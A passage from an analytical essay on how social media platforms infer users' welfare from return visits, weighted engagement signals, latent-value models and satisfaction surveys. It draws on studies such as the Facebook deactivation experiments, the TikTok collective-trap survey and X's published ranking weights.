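Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data generated from the model itself. They simulated one user choosing among 1,000 items, each described by ten numbers. The method recovered the hidden values accurately when impulse faded four times as fast as utility, but it made very large errors in the user's two lists when impulse and utility faded equally fast.

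Further simulations compared recommending by the recovered utility list with recommending by the sum of the impulse and utility lists, which stood in for engagement. Recommending by the recovered list achieved the highest utility possible. Recommending by engagement achieved little more than half as much once the two lists conflicted even slightly. The size of this gap partly reflects the choice to weight impulse and utility equally, and real engagement may mix them differently.

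The amount of data the method needs is also a concern. The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Somebody who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of people who behave alike, which would make the method feasible but give those people the same estimated tastes.

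The paper uses return visits as evidence of utility, but warns against simply maximising them. A platform trying to maximise daily active users might make every session as moreish as possible, so that the impulsive effect did not fade before the next visit.

### Habit

The assumption that only utility has lasting effects is hard to reconcile with habit formation. In the "Digital Addiction" experiment, people paid to cut down on social media were still using it less up to six weeks after the payments ended. If using less now reduces use for weeks, then using more now presumably raises it for weeks, whether or not the user benefits. A method that separates fast effects from slow ones would count this slow effect as utility.

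How much habit distorts the ranking of content depends on what builds the habit. If every visit strengthens it equally, habit inflates the estimated value of all content by a similar amount and the ranking stays roughly the same. If moreish content builds habits faster, the method will rank that content too highly, which is the error it was designed to prevent.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addictive behaviour, in which a user's visits may have little to do with their experience on the platform. They reply that earlier research found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so they expect returns to give better "directional" information than engagement does. The claim is modest and quite plausible, but it would still be worth checking whether users return less when the content gets worse. If someone comes back just as often however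 bad the feed is, their returns give the platform no information.

### When dissatisfied users leave

A platform can usually measure only the people who still visit. In the table above, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lowers average utility across all potential users from 0.50 to 0.48, but the measured average among visitors rises from 0.50 to 0.60. It rises only because the 20 per cent of users who had been gaining just 0.10 each have left. The remaining 80 per cent averaged 0.60 before the change too.

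A company can avoid this mistake by following everyone who was present when an experiment began and counting those who leave. Even then, the experiment can show that fewer people are leaving although the change will eventually shrink the platform. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) describes this problem using a model of a platform that new users constantly join and existing users constantly leave.

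One of Ma's examples has two visible groups of users, half of the newcomers belonging to each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of recommendations is 0.75 for one group and 0.25 for the other. The probability that a user leaves in each period is

(1 − quality) × (1 − e)

where e is 0.75 for loyal users and 0.25 for fickle ones, and the platform can't observe it. A new algorithm raises quality for the poorly served group from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to 0.70.

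In the first period after the change, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent, and average quality rises. The number of users grows for two periods and then falls. It stays above its old level until the seventh period and eventually settles about 3.5 per cent below that level.

This happens because well-served users tend to stay for a long time and so make up three-quarters of the platform's users. A slight increase in their chance of leaving each period loses the platform many periods of future use, but few of those losses occur at the start. The poorly served group turns over quickly, so nearly all of its improvement appears early.

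The example is theoretical, and Ma measures success by the number of users, which is not the same as welfare. The example also requires a large gain for the people who leave soonest and a small loss for the people who stay longest. That pattern seems plausible for a company trying to win over casual users. If the company takes retention as evidence of welfare, it could adopt a change that its most satisfied users dislike, and its early retention figures would support the decision.

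### Users who stay because others do

The objections so far concern visits that are impulsive, habitual or badly measured. But some people deliberately return to a platform because everyone else is there, even though they wish it did not exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024; final version in the *American Economic Review*, December 2025) measured how common this is among American college students. A user is in a trap if they would rather use the platform than be the only person to leave it, but would prefer that nobody used it.

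They surveyed students about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram in the following two months. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student answered a series of questions offering different amounts of money, which narrowed down how much four weeks without the platform was worth to them. The researchers told students that they might have to act on their answers, so misstating a preference could cost them something. The questions covered three situations:

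1. The student deactivates their account while everyone else carries on.
2. The student deactivates after the researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to do so for money.
3. One decision applies to all participating students at the university, including the student who makes it.

The third question allowed negative answers, since a student might be willing to give up money to have everyone's account deactivated.

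| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required once others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment the student would give up to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users willing to pay to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

If a platform took these students' continued use as evidence, it would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 to each of them over four weeks. But on average they would have paid $24 for nobody on campus to have it. These figures imply that the average user would find being the only one without TikTok $79 worse than nobody on campus having it. Consistent with this, students who did not use the platforms would have paid an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

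The result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Most Instagram users did not want everyone to leave, and the median user valued keeping it at about $10.

The sample is also selective. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

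A further difficulty is that no mass deactivation took place. The researchers had said they would carry one out at a university if they recruited more than two-thirds of its students, but they never reached that share. They acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence no more highly than the others did.

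The answers to the second and third questions also seem inconsistent. Students wanted $39 to leave TikTok after their fellow students had been asked to leave, yet they would have paid to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy being among the few who still have access. Another possibility is that students disapprove of other people's scrolling and welcomed the chance to stop it.

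To test for a general dislike of technology companies or phone use, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. The value of the apps fell when the decision covered everyone, but remained large and positive. This is some evidence against a general dislike, but it does not rule out the second explanation, because few people disapprove of maps the way many disapprove of TikTok.

For a platform that relies on return visits, the trap matters most when it changes how people feel about being absent. Bursztyn and colleagues point to iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so make it obvious who lacks an iPhone. Such a feature gives people a reason to stay but nothing they value. In the two-self model, it would lower W and increase visits. A well-meaning platform that tested it would see retention improve and might conclude that users liked it.

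### Paying people to stay away

If people benefit from returning to a platform, staying away should leave them worse off. Several research teams have tested this by paying people to stay away. The largest study before 2025 was *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to do so, which suggests a substantial benefit. Yet deactivation slightly improved subjective well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations.

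People who had deactivated their accounts also used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Either the break had weakened a habit, or they had found that they missed Facebook less than they expected. In both cases, anyone judging by their earlier daily visits would have overestimated Facebook's value to them.

Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with researchers at Meta, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off for six weeks, and offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone went through a deactivation. In surveys before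 and after, they asked participants how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

The longer break improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes the project tested. Both effects are small. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

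These results count against the idea that every regular user gains a lot from returning. They are much weaker evidence about users in general, because the experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. Even a platform that greatly benefited most of its users would have some who were nearly indifferent to it. The two-self model predicts that these users would lose little by quitting, but it does not predict that they would feel slightly better afterward.

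Each participant also left while nearly everyone else stayed. If being the only one absent is unpleasant, as it seems to be for many TikTok users, the experiment understates how much better people would feel if everyone left together. Participants also knew what the study involved, and may have reported feeling better because they thought they should.

The experiment also tracked phone use. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The 0.041 figure therefore compares Instagram with other apps rather than with time spent offline. This also suggests that for many people, the alternative to using one app is using another. If the alternatives are no better, people can keep returning to an app for years while gaining very little.

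## Estimating value from many kinds of behaviour

Besides return visits, a platform can record whether people who see a post like it, reply to it, linger over it, send it to a friend or report it. Each of these actions is some evidence of the post's value to them. To use all this evidence, the platform needs a rule for combining it.

Platforms usually score content by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, as X does for its feed. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite leaked documents in which TikTok's score combined predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time in this way. Employees typically choose the weights, guided by A/B experiments, user surveys and their own judgement.

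### The weights X published

X's description of its feed, discussed earlier, left out the weights. X released them in August 2026 along with much more of its code, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists weights of 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for replying, quoting or sharing by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for reposting and 0.5 for liking.

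X has kept adjusting these weights. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial account of changes to the code, reports that by early December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on marking a post "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Changes of this size can reverse a ranking. The table below uses the weights reported for X and invented predictions.

| | August weight | December weight | Bread recipe | Celebrity rumour |
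|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 10% | 4% |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Score in August | | | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| Score in December | | | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The rumour ranks first in August because people forward it, but the recipe ranks first in December, even though readers would do the same things with each post in both months and gain the same amount from it.

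JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, points out that comments in the code give an action's rarity as one reason for a large weight. The August weights count copying a link 40 times as much as a like, but this does not necessarily mean that it shows 40 times as much value. If readers like 4 per cent of posts and copy the links of 0.1 per cent, each action adds 0.02 to the average score.

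The weights have also changed too much to be taken as measurements of value. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted the same as 27 retweets and a like the same as half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with 10 times as much in August 2026, and what a reply reveals about a reader can hardly have changed that much in three years.

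Badly chosen weights can do harm. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave all of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Milli, Pierson and Garg report that the company's internal evidence linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

X's formula also rewards reading time. Each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds count for as much as a like predicted with certainty did in August. The Knight First Amendment Institute had welcomed the apparent absence of such predictions from the 2023 formula, reasoning that people can't help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. In October 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, described new models to predict viewing time and find posts that people will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*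 observed that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

### One anchor for everything else

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed estimating what each action reveals instead of setting its weight by hand. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. Social scientists handle political ideology and quality of life in much the same way, inferring something they can't observe from several things they can. The platform would then rank items by

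P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

A network of arrows shows what influences what. For example, one arrow runs from value to clicking, because value influences whether someone clicks. Another runs from opening a tweet to replying, because nobody can reply to a tweet before opening it.

Behaviour alone cannot reveal value, so the method adds an assumption about the meaning of one action, called the anchor. For Twitter, the researchers chose "See less often", a button for unwelcome notifications, and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

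An example with invented numbers shows how one such assumption can help a platform interpret other behaviours. Suppose that users press the button on 2 per cent of the items they don't value, whatever else they have done with those items, and never on items they do value. Suppose also that they press it on 0.7 per cent of the items they click. If they valued none of the clicked items, the rate would be 2 per cent, so the unvalued share must be 0.7 ÷ 2 = 35 per cent, and a clicked item has a 65 per cent chance of being valued. If they press the button on 0.2 per cent of the items they reply to, the same calculation gives those items a 90 per cent chance of being valued.

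Nobody can observe the 2 per cent directly, so it is calculated from the overall rate and a guess about how many items people value. If users press the button on 1 per cent of all items and value half of them, every press falls on the other half, which gives 2 per cent. If they value three-quarters, the figure becomes 4 per cent, and the chance that a user values an item rises to 82.5 per cent after a click and 95 per cent after a reply. The order stays the same, so Milli and colleagues regard the guess as fairly unimportant for ranking. It would matter more to a platform deciding whether to send a notification, because that decision depends on the level of value and not just the order.

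In practice, other actions do affect whether people press the button. The full method allows for this under three assumptions:

1. Whatever else the user did, valued and unvalued items draw the anchor at different rates.
2. The anchor does not influence any other behaviour in the network. This is plausible if pressing it is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
3. Once a user has pressed the anchor, the actions leading up to it reveal nothing more about value. A press after a click means the same as a press without one.

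To see why these are enough, take one pattern of behaviour, such as clicking and watching the video without replying. Let x be the share of all items that show this pattern and are valued, and y the share that show it and are not. If valued items with this pattern draw the anchor at rate r₁ and unvalued ones at rate r₀, then

share with the pattern and the anchor = r₁x + r₀y

share with the pattern and no anchor = (1 − r₁)x + (1 − r₀)y

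The platform can count everything on the left. If it also knows the two rates, r₁ and r₀, it can solve the two equations for the two unknowns as long as the rates differ, which is the first assumption. The chance of value for this pattern is then x/(x + y).

The second assumption means the rates depend only on value and on the few actions with arrows into the anchor. The third lets the platform calculate these rates from the assumed meaning of the anchor, the assumed share of valued items, and how common those actions are among valued and unvalued items.

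The platform can't observe that last quantity either. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that the two sets differed in no other relevant way.

### What the method found on Twitter

The researchers applied the method to three days of data on Twitter's automated notifications, such as a message that several people had just liked somebody's tweet, covering millions of users. They compared three versions of the network. The first, known as naive Bayes, assumed that each action depended only on value. The second added arrows wherever one action was required for another. The third, the full model, also had arrows from clicking and opening to the anchor.

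Each version started from a 50 per cent chance that the user valued a notification. The table shows each version's estimate after a single action, before the researchers replaced impossible values with 0 or 1.

| Action | Naive Bayes | Without arrows to the anchor | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
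| Watch the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The naive model gave negative probabilities for 8 of the 13 actions the researchers examined. In the simple case, this would happen if users pressed the button on more than 2 per cent of clicked items, because the calculated share of unvalued items among them would then exceed 100 per cent. The model's assumption that the actions are related only through value was plainly wrong.

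The second version's estimates were mostly possible values, but 8 of the 12 actions other than opting out of notifications lowered the estimated chance that a user valued the item. Milli and colleagues traced this to people who clicked to find out what a notification was about and then pressed "See less often". Suppose, in the simple case, that people value 65 per cent of the items they click, and that clicking doubles the rate at which they press the button on an unvalued item, from 2 to 4 per cent. They would then press it on 1.4 per cent of clicked items. An analyst who still divided by 2 per cent would conclude that 70 per cent of clicked items were unvalued and only 30 per cent were valued. The missing arrows led to much the same mistake on Twitter.

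The full model also accounted for combinations of actions. A long stay in the app was good evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen (0.906), but not if they had clicked it in the notifications tab (0.641), since they were already in the app. A plain weighted sum gives the long stay the same weight in both cases. X's engineers have added some combinations by hand, such as by giving extra weight to a predicted reply when two users follow each other.

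But the figure for clicks owes less to the anchor than it seems to. In the full model, clicking is one of the actions that feed into the anchor, so its relation to value comes from the comparison with random notifications. The equations then reduce to roughly

chance of value after a click = 1 − 0.5 × (click rate when random ÷ click rate when chosen)

The button no longer affects the result. The result would be 0.652 if people clicked random notifications about 70 per cent as often as those the algorithm chose. An algorithm that got better at attracting clicks by any means would widen the gap between these click rates and make clicks look more valuable. Milli and colleagues warn that when an algorithm is trained to win clicks, users may click its notifications more often for reasons other than value.

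### Checking a measure of something invisible

A higher click rate could not show that the measure works, because the whole point was to measure something other than engagement. Milli and colleagues turned instead to a standard handbook on educational and psychological testing, which describes five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid:

1. Content: whether the recorded behaviours cover enough of what "value" means. A platform that recorded only clicks would fail here.
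2. Cognitive processes: whether people act for the reasons assumed. Twitter users sometimes favourited a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favourite would have been a risky anchor.
3. Internal structure: whether the actions relate to one another and to value as theory predicts.
4. Relations with other variables: whether the measure agrees with outside evidence, such as survey answers about what people value.
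5. Consequences: whether fewer people complain or quit once the platform ranks by it.

They tested only the third. They did not check the estimates against what users said, or report what happened when Twitter used the estimates to rank notifications. The test of internal structure is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers added the arrows to the anchor after seeing that the results without them were unreasonable. The final results therefore look reasonable partly because of how the researchers chose the model.

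Some of the results are also open to doubt. Lingering for more than 20 seconds comes out as better evidence of value than a favourite or a retweet, though people also linger over things that appal them. Quoting a tweet gets a perfect score of 1.0, but people often quote tweets to mock them. An indignant user may not press "See less often" because they enjoy the argument.

Content that people find hard to resist is a bigger problem for the method. Suppose users find a set of prank clips so hard to resist that they press the button on only 0.2 per cent of them, even though on reflection they value none of them. The simple calculation would give these clips a 90 per cent chance of being valued. The anchor identifies content that annoys people, but someone may regret a whole evening of watching even though no single clip annoyed them.

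Richer feedback might catch some of this. In October 2026 Meta announced tools that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that language models combine these requests with thousands of signals such as likes, comments and viewing. A user who wrote "no more pranks, they keep me up" would give a reason that a button could not record. Such a sentence could be an anchor for interpreting other behaviour, but Meta describes the tools as a way to make recommendations more relevant and does not claim to have measured value with them.

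### Comparing choices with ratings

The method in *Recommendation and Temptation* can deal with irresistible content in principle, because it estimates the temptation as well as the benefit. Anwar and colleagues give each item two hidden quantities for each user: enrichment, u, and temptation, v (which is unrelated to the v for value used earlier). When choosing what to watch, the user follows one mixture of the two, and when rating it afterwards, another:

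choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The key assumption is that f is larger than c, because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose c = 0.25 and f = 0.75. A documentary with u = 8 and v = 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5, while a prank clip with u = 2 and v = 8 has the reverse. A platform that knew both scores and both mixtures could work backwards:

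u = (3 × rating score − choice score) ÷ 2

This gives 8 for the documentary and 2 for the clip. The platform needs both kinds of data to work out these values, and the assumed mixtures must be right. In practice, it must estimate the mixtures too.

Because people may ignore the most enriching item, like the unwatched *Lawrence of Arabia*, Anwar and colleagues also include the user's alternatives away from the platform. They assume that these have choice scores following a bell curve, and that a short survey can establish how enriching they are on average. The platform then recommends the item with the highest expected benefit:

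(chance of being chosen × u) + (chance of being ignored × average enrichment of the alternatives)

In the next example, the alternatives have an average choice score of 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average enrichment is 3 for someone who would otherwise be gambling online and 7 for a student who would otherwise be revising for an exam.

| Recommendation | Choice score | Chance of being chosen | Expected benefit to the gambler | Expected benefit to the student |
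|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary (u = 8, v = 2) | 3.5 | 31% | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Popular science show (u = 6, v = 6) | 6.0 | 98% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Prank clip (u = 2, v = 8) | 6.5 | 99% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The gambler should get the science show, which is less enriching than the documentary but tempting enough to keep them from betting. The student should get the documentary, mainly because they will probably ignore it and go back to work. Anwar and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at the time.

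The evidence for the method comes from simulations. In one set, 1,000 artificial users chose among 250 items, and the method gave them more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Another started from MovieLens, a site where about 201,000 people had given 32 million film ratings. MovieLens had no record of which films people had turned down, so the researchers constructed a history of recommendations and choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment, fitted their model, and then ran a further simulation that treated the fitted values as the truth, in which the method again did best.

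Anwar and colleagues did not test their method's recommendations on real users. They tested it in a simulation generated from the same model in which its rule was proven optimal, which gives the rule a large advantage. The results still show that the estimates can be good enough to be useful when the model's assumptions hold. Anwar and colleagues think the method suits services such as YouTube and Netflix better than feeds like Instagram, where people consume most posts by scrolling past them.

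### Faithful signals and noisy ones

Most platforms still use weighted sums, which are simple and easy for their staff to interpret. Milli, Pierson and Garg ask how a platform that cares about its users should choose the weights, given that some behaviours are harder to predict than others. They define a behaviour's faithfulness to value as how much more likely a user is to take that action on the better of two items than on the worse. "Better" means better on reflection. If nobody is manipulating the system, the weights most likely to put the better item first follow a simple rule:

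weight ∝ faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1. Likes are three times as faithful, but people give them less often, so the platform has fewer examples to learn from and its predictions of likes have a variance of 9. The rule gives likes a third as much weight as clicks.

| Weight on clicks : weight on likes | Chance that the better item ranks first |
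|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 76% |
| 0 : 1 | 76% |
| 1 : 3 (in proportion to faithfulness) | 78% |
| 1 : 1 | 81% |
| 3 : 1 (optimal) | 84% |

A team that gave likes more weight than clicks because a like means more would do worse than one that weighted them equally. In practice, Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because viewing data were more plentiful, while YouTube gave more weight to likes and dislikes to curb misleading titles.

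The rule can also justify a large weight on a rare action. If copying a link were the same as giving a like except 40 times rarer, its faithfulness would be 40 times smaller and its variance 1,600 times smaller, so the rule would give it 40 times the weight. X's ratio in August would then be correct. If X's predictions of link-copying are proportionately less accurate, as seems likely given how rare it is, the ratio should be lower.

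Milli, Pierson and Garg applied the framework to about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights gave users more value than weights chosen without accounting for noise. The framework's weights also reduced misinformation and favoured higher-quality websites, although neither aim was part of the researchers' definition of value. However, a platform can use the framework only if it already has some evidence of how faithfully each behaviour reflects what users value.

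### How creators respond

Creators can change what they make once they know what the ranking rewards. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", BuzzFeed's chief executive warned the company that the change was encouraging divisive content. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties felt forced to make their posts more negative and took more extreme policy positions as a result.

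In the full model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, two creators can spend effort on provoking each behaviour without improving their items. They put more effort into behaviours that carry more weight and are easier to manipulate. Because manipulation is equally hard for both, they make the same effort and neither gains an advantage. This wastes their effort but leaves the user no worse off. Giving more weight to behaviours that are hard to fake therefore helps creators in this model, but not users.

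That conclusion assumes that each item's value is fixed and that the tricks don't harm the user. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier drop both assumptions in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, where creators choose how much to invest in both quality and tricks. In their model, creators who invest more in one tend to invest more in the other, and the researchers found the same correlation in Twitter data.

Their model also implies that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending at random. In a simple illustration, tricks add to a video's engagement and subtract from the user's benefit. One video has a quality of 3 and no tricks, so its engagement and benefit are both 3. Another has a quality of 4 and tricks worth 3, so its engagement is 7 and its benefit is 1. Ranking by engagement always shows the second video, while picking at random gives an average benefit of 2. In the full model,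 ranking by engagement also produces less engagement than ranking by quality would.

Immorlica and her co-authors show that if a platform tries to solve this by making tricks harder to use, for instance by detecting misleading titles, the average quality of what people consume can fall. This is probably because creators who use fewer tricks have less need to make up for them with good content. Users may still gain overall from seeing fewer tricks, so the platform would have to consider both effects.

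Within months of X publishing its weights, Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* advised creators in November to write posts whose links people would copy, because each copy was worth 20 points. It also warned them not to ask for copies, because X's code checked for "copy link bait". By December, according to Mick, X was labelling posts that fished for replies, shares or clicks, so that its ranking could ignore the predictions they had inflated. He could not confirm that X had switched on the step of ignoring those predictions. X has kept some of its defences secret, including the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it expects spammers would use the code to get around them.

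## Asking users through surveys and ratings

A platform that distrusts clicks and return visits as evidence can ask people what they thought. Few viewers will fill in a questionnaire about even one video, so the answers will cover only a tiny share of what people see. To rank a whole feed this way, the platform has to predict what people would have answered about everything else.

### From a few answers to a ranking

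The usual procedure is to survey a sample of users, train a model to predict their answers from data the platform already has, and rank by the predictions. YouTube described its version in the post from about 2021. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and asks them to explain low or high ratings. Only videos that earn four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime", the company's name for viewing that people consider valuable. A model trained on the answers then predicts how everyone else would have responded.

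Suppose the model predicts an 80 per cent chance that a viewer would give four or five stars to a ten-minute cookery lesson, and a 30 per cent chance for a 20-minute compilation of pranks. If the viewer would finish either one, ranking by watch time puts the pranks first. Ranking by expected valued watch time puts the lesson first, because it scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes and the pranks score 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes.

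Arab News reported on an early form of this system, which promoted videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. The system's engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling that people can have after watching hours of uninspired programmes.

Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) explains that the company tries to move posts up the feed if they are like the ones people call worthwhile, and down if they are like the ones people don't. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes how the company looked in the answers for signs that someone might find a link worthwhile, then combined these with the type of post, who it came from and how much engagement it had received.

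Facebook needs predictions because it has so many posts to score. Facebook (2021) put the number at more than 1,000 posts per user per day for more than two billion people, or over two trillion scores a day. The survey answer serves the same purpose here as the anchor in the Twitter study.

### Errors in the answers

The most obvious problem is that surveys produce too few answers. Kleinberg and colleagues note that they yield orders of magnitude less data than engagement does. A platform can measure every user's session length without asking anything, but only some users reply to a survey. Suppose star ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a platform wants to detect an improvement of 0.02 stars. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about 16 × 1.2² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 58,000 answers for each version of the feed. If 2 per cent of people reply, it has to interrupt about 2.9 million users per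 version to test one small change.

A larger survey reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In this invented example, viewers who regret a prank clip tend to close the app without answering:

| | Lecture | Prank clip |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers glad they watched | 70% | 50% |
| Reply rate among glad viewers | 4% | 6% |
| Reply rate among the rest | 4% | 2% |
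| Share of replies that are favourable | 70% | 75% |

The survey ranks the clip above the lecture, and even a million replies would not change that. Weighting the replies to match the ages and countries of all viewers would not correct the bias if glad viewers in every group reply more often. YouTube checks its predictions against survey responses it has held back, but this would miss the bias too, because those responses also come from people who chose to answer. A platform could estimate the bias by paying a small random group of viewers enough that nearly all reply, then checking whether the share of favourable replies falls.

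The wording of a survey question determines what it measures. A star rating invites people to compare a video with other videos, whereas "worth your time" asks them to consider what else they could have done, which is closer to measuring the video's value minus the value of the best alternative. But a question about one video can't detect a session that went on too long. Someone may truthfully call each of 20 videos worthwhile and still wish they had stopped after six. Facebook has also tested asking whether a post is inspirational. Gupta wrote that people had told the company they wanted more uplifting posts, but presumably few of them wanted only uplifting posts.

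Mood also affects the answers. Suppose everyone takes half a star off any video they watch after midnight, and half of prank viewing but a tenth of lecture viewing happens then. The pranks lose 0.25 stars on average and the lectures 0.05, so the time of day alone puts the pranks 0.2 stars behind. The platform might correct for the hour, but if people give low ratings late at night because they regret staying up, the correction would remove evidence of the regret the platform wanted to detect. Moods matter less in an A/B experiment, because random assignment spreads tired and cheerful users evenly between the two versions.

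People can also be satisfied with something because they have been misled. YouTube gives the example of viewers who report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It does not want to recommend these videos, so it pays trained evaluators to judge the quality of information in videos and channels. A model then extends their judgements to the rest of the site, as another does with survey answers. The flat-Earth viewers might withdraw their ratings if they learned the truth, so by the standard of reflective endorsement, those ratings are poor evidence even of the viewers' own welfare.

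### How predictions drift back towards engagement

The prediction model can use only information that the platform has about every video and viewer, and most of that is behaviour. Suppose 90 per cent of people who finish a woodwork video are satisfied, but only 40 per cent of people who finish a prank clip. If 70 per cent of the survey answers concern woodwork and the rest concern pranks, average satisfaction is 75 per cent. A model given only the fact that a viewer finished the video would predict 75 per cent for both. Ranking by predicted satisfaction would then be the same as ranking by how likely people are to finish, even though the average prediction would exactly match the average of the held-back answers.

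Giving the model the topic of each video would fix this example. But the problem would return with any new format the survey had barely covered, because the model would have to rely on how people responded to it. Ranking by the predictions also moves videos the model has overrated towards the top of the feed, so the videos people see most are, on average, worse than predicted.

The predicted answer is only one input to the final score. Meta says that Facebook uses its "worth your time" surveys alongside predictions of whether a user will comment and whether a post will start a conversation. Gupta said that engagement would remain one of many signals. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys together with viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. None of these accounts gives the weights, so an outsider can't tell how much the surveys affect the final score. The Mozilla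 Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, despite saying that it optimises for satisfaction.

Even an altruistic platform might give the surveys a small weight. Under the rule that Milli, Pierson and Garg derived, a predicted survey answer would get a tenth of the weight of a predicted click if it were three times as faithful but had 30 times the variance because so few people had answered. The rule is sensible for ranking individual posts but less so for a whole feed, where errors in individual predictions tend to cancel out but a consistent bias towards moreish content does not.

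### Using surveys for diagnosis

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use surveys to find out whether its content is more like salad or more like junk food, which takes far fewer answers than optimising survey results. If changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, the platform can go on optimising engagement, using all the data it has. If they tend to lower satisfaction, it should rely on engagement less.

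YouTube reports one case in which both measures seem to have improved. After it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, and its surveys and feedback suggested that most viewers did not want recommendations of that general kind. This is the company's own account, and one favourable case doesn't show that the same is true of its other content.

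A platform can learn more by asking people about a whole session and comparing the answers with how long it lasted. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a survey gives an estimate, possibly a noisy one, of the session's utility. They prove that the relation between average utility and session length depends on whether span (q) or moreishness (p) is larger:

- If q is greater than p, utility rises with length once sessions are long enough. It rises throughout if v is more than 2W.
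- If p is greater than q, utility falls with length once sessions are long enough. It falls throughout if v is less than 2W.
- If p and q are equal, utility rises with length if v is more than 2W, and not otherwise.

If q is larger, an unusually long session is most likely long because the user kept wanting more. If p is larger, it is probably because the user wanted to leave but was slow to do so.

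For sessions of t items, with β = q/p, the average number of wanted items is

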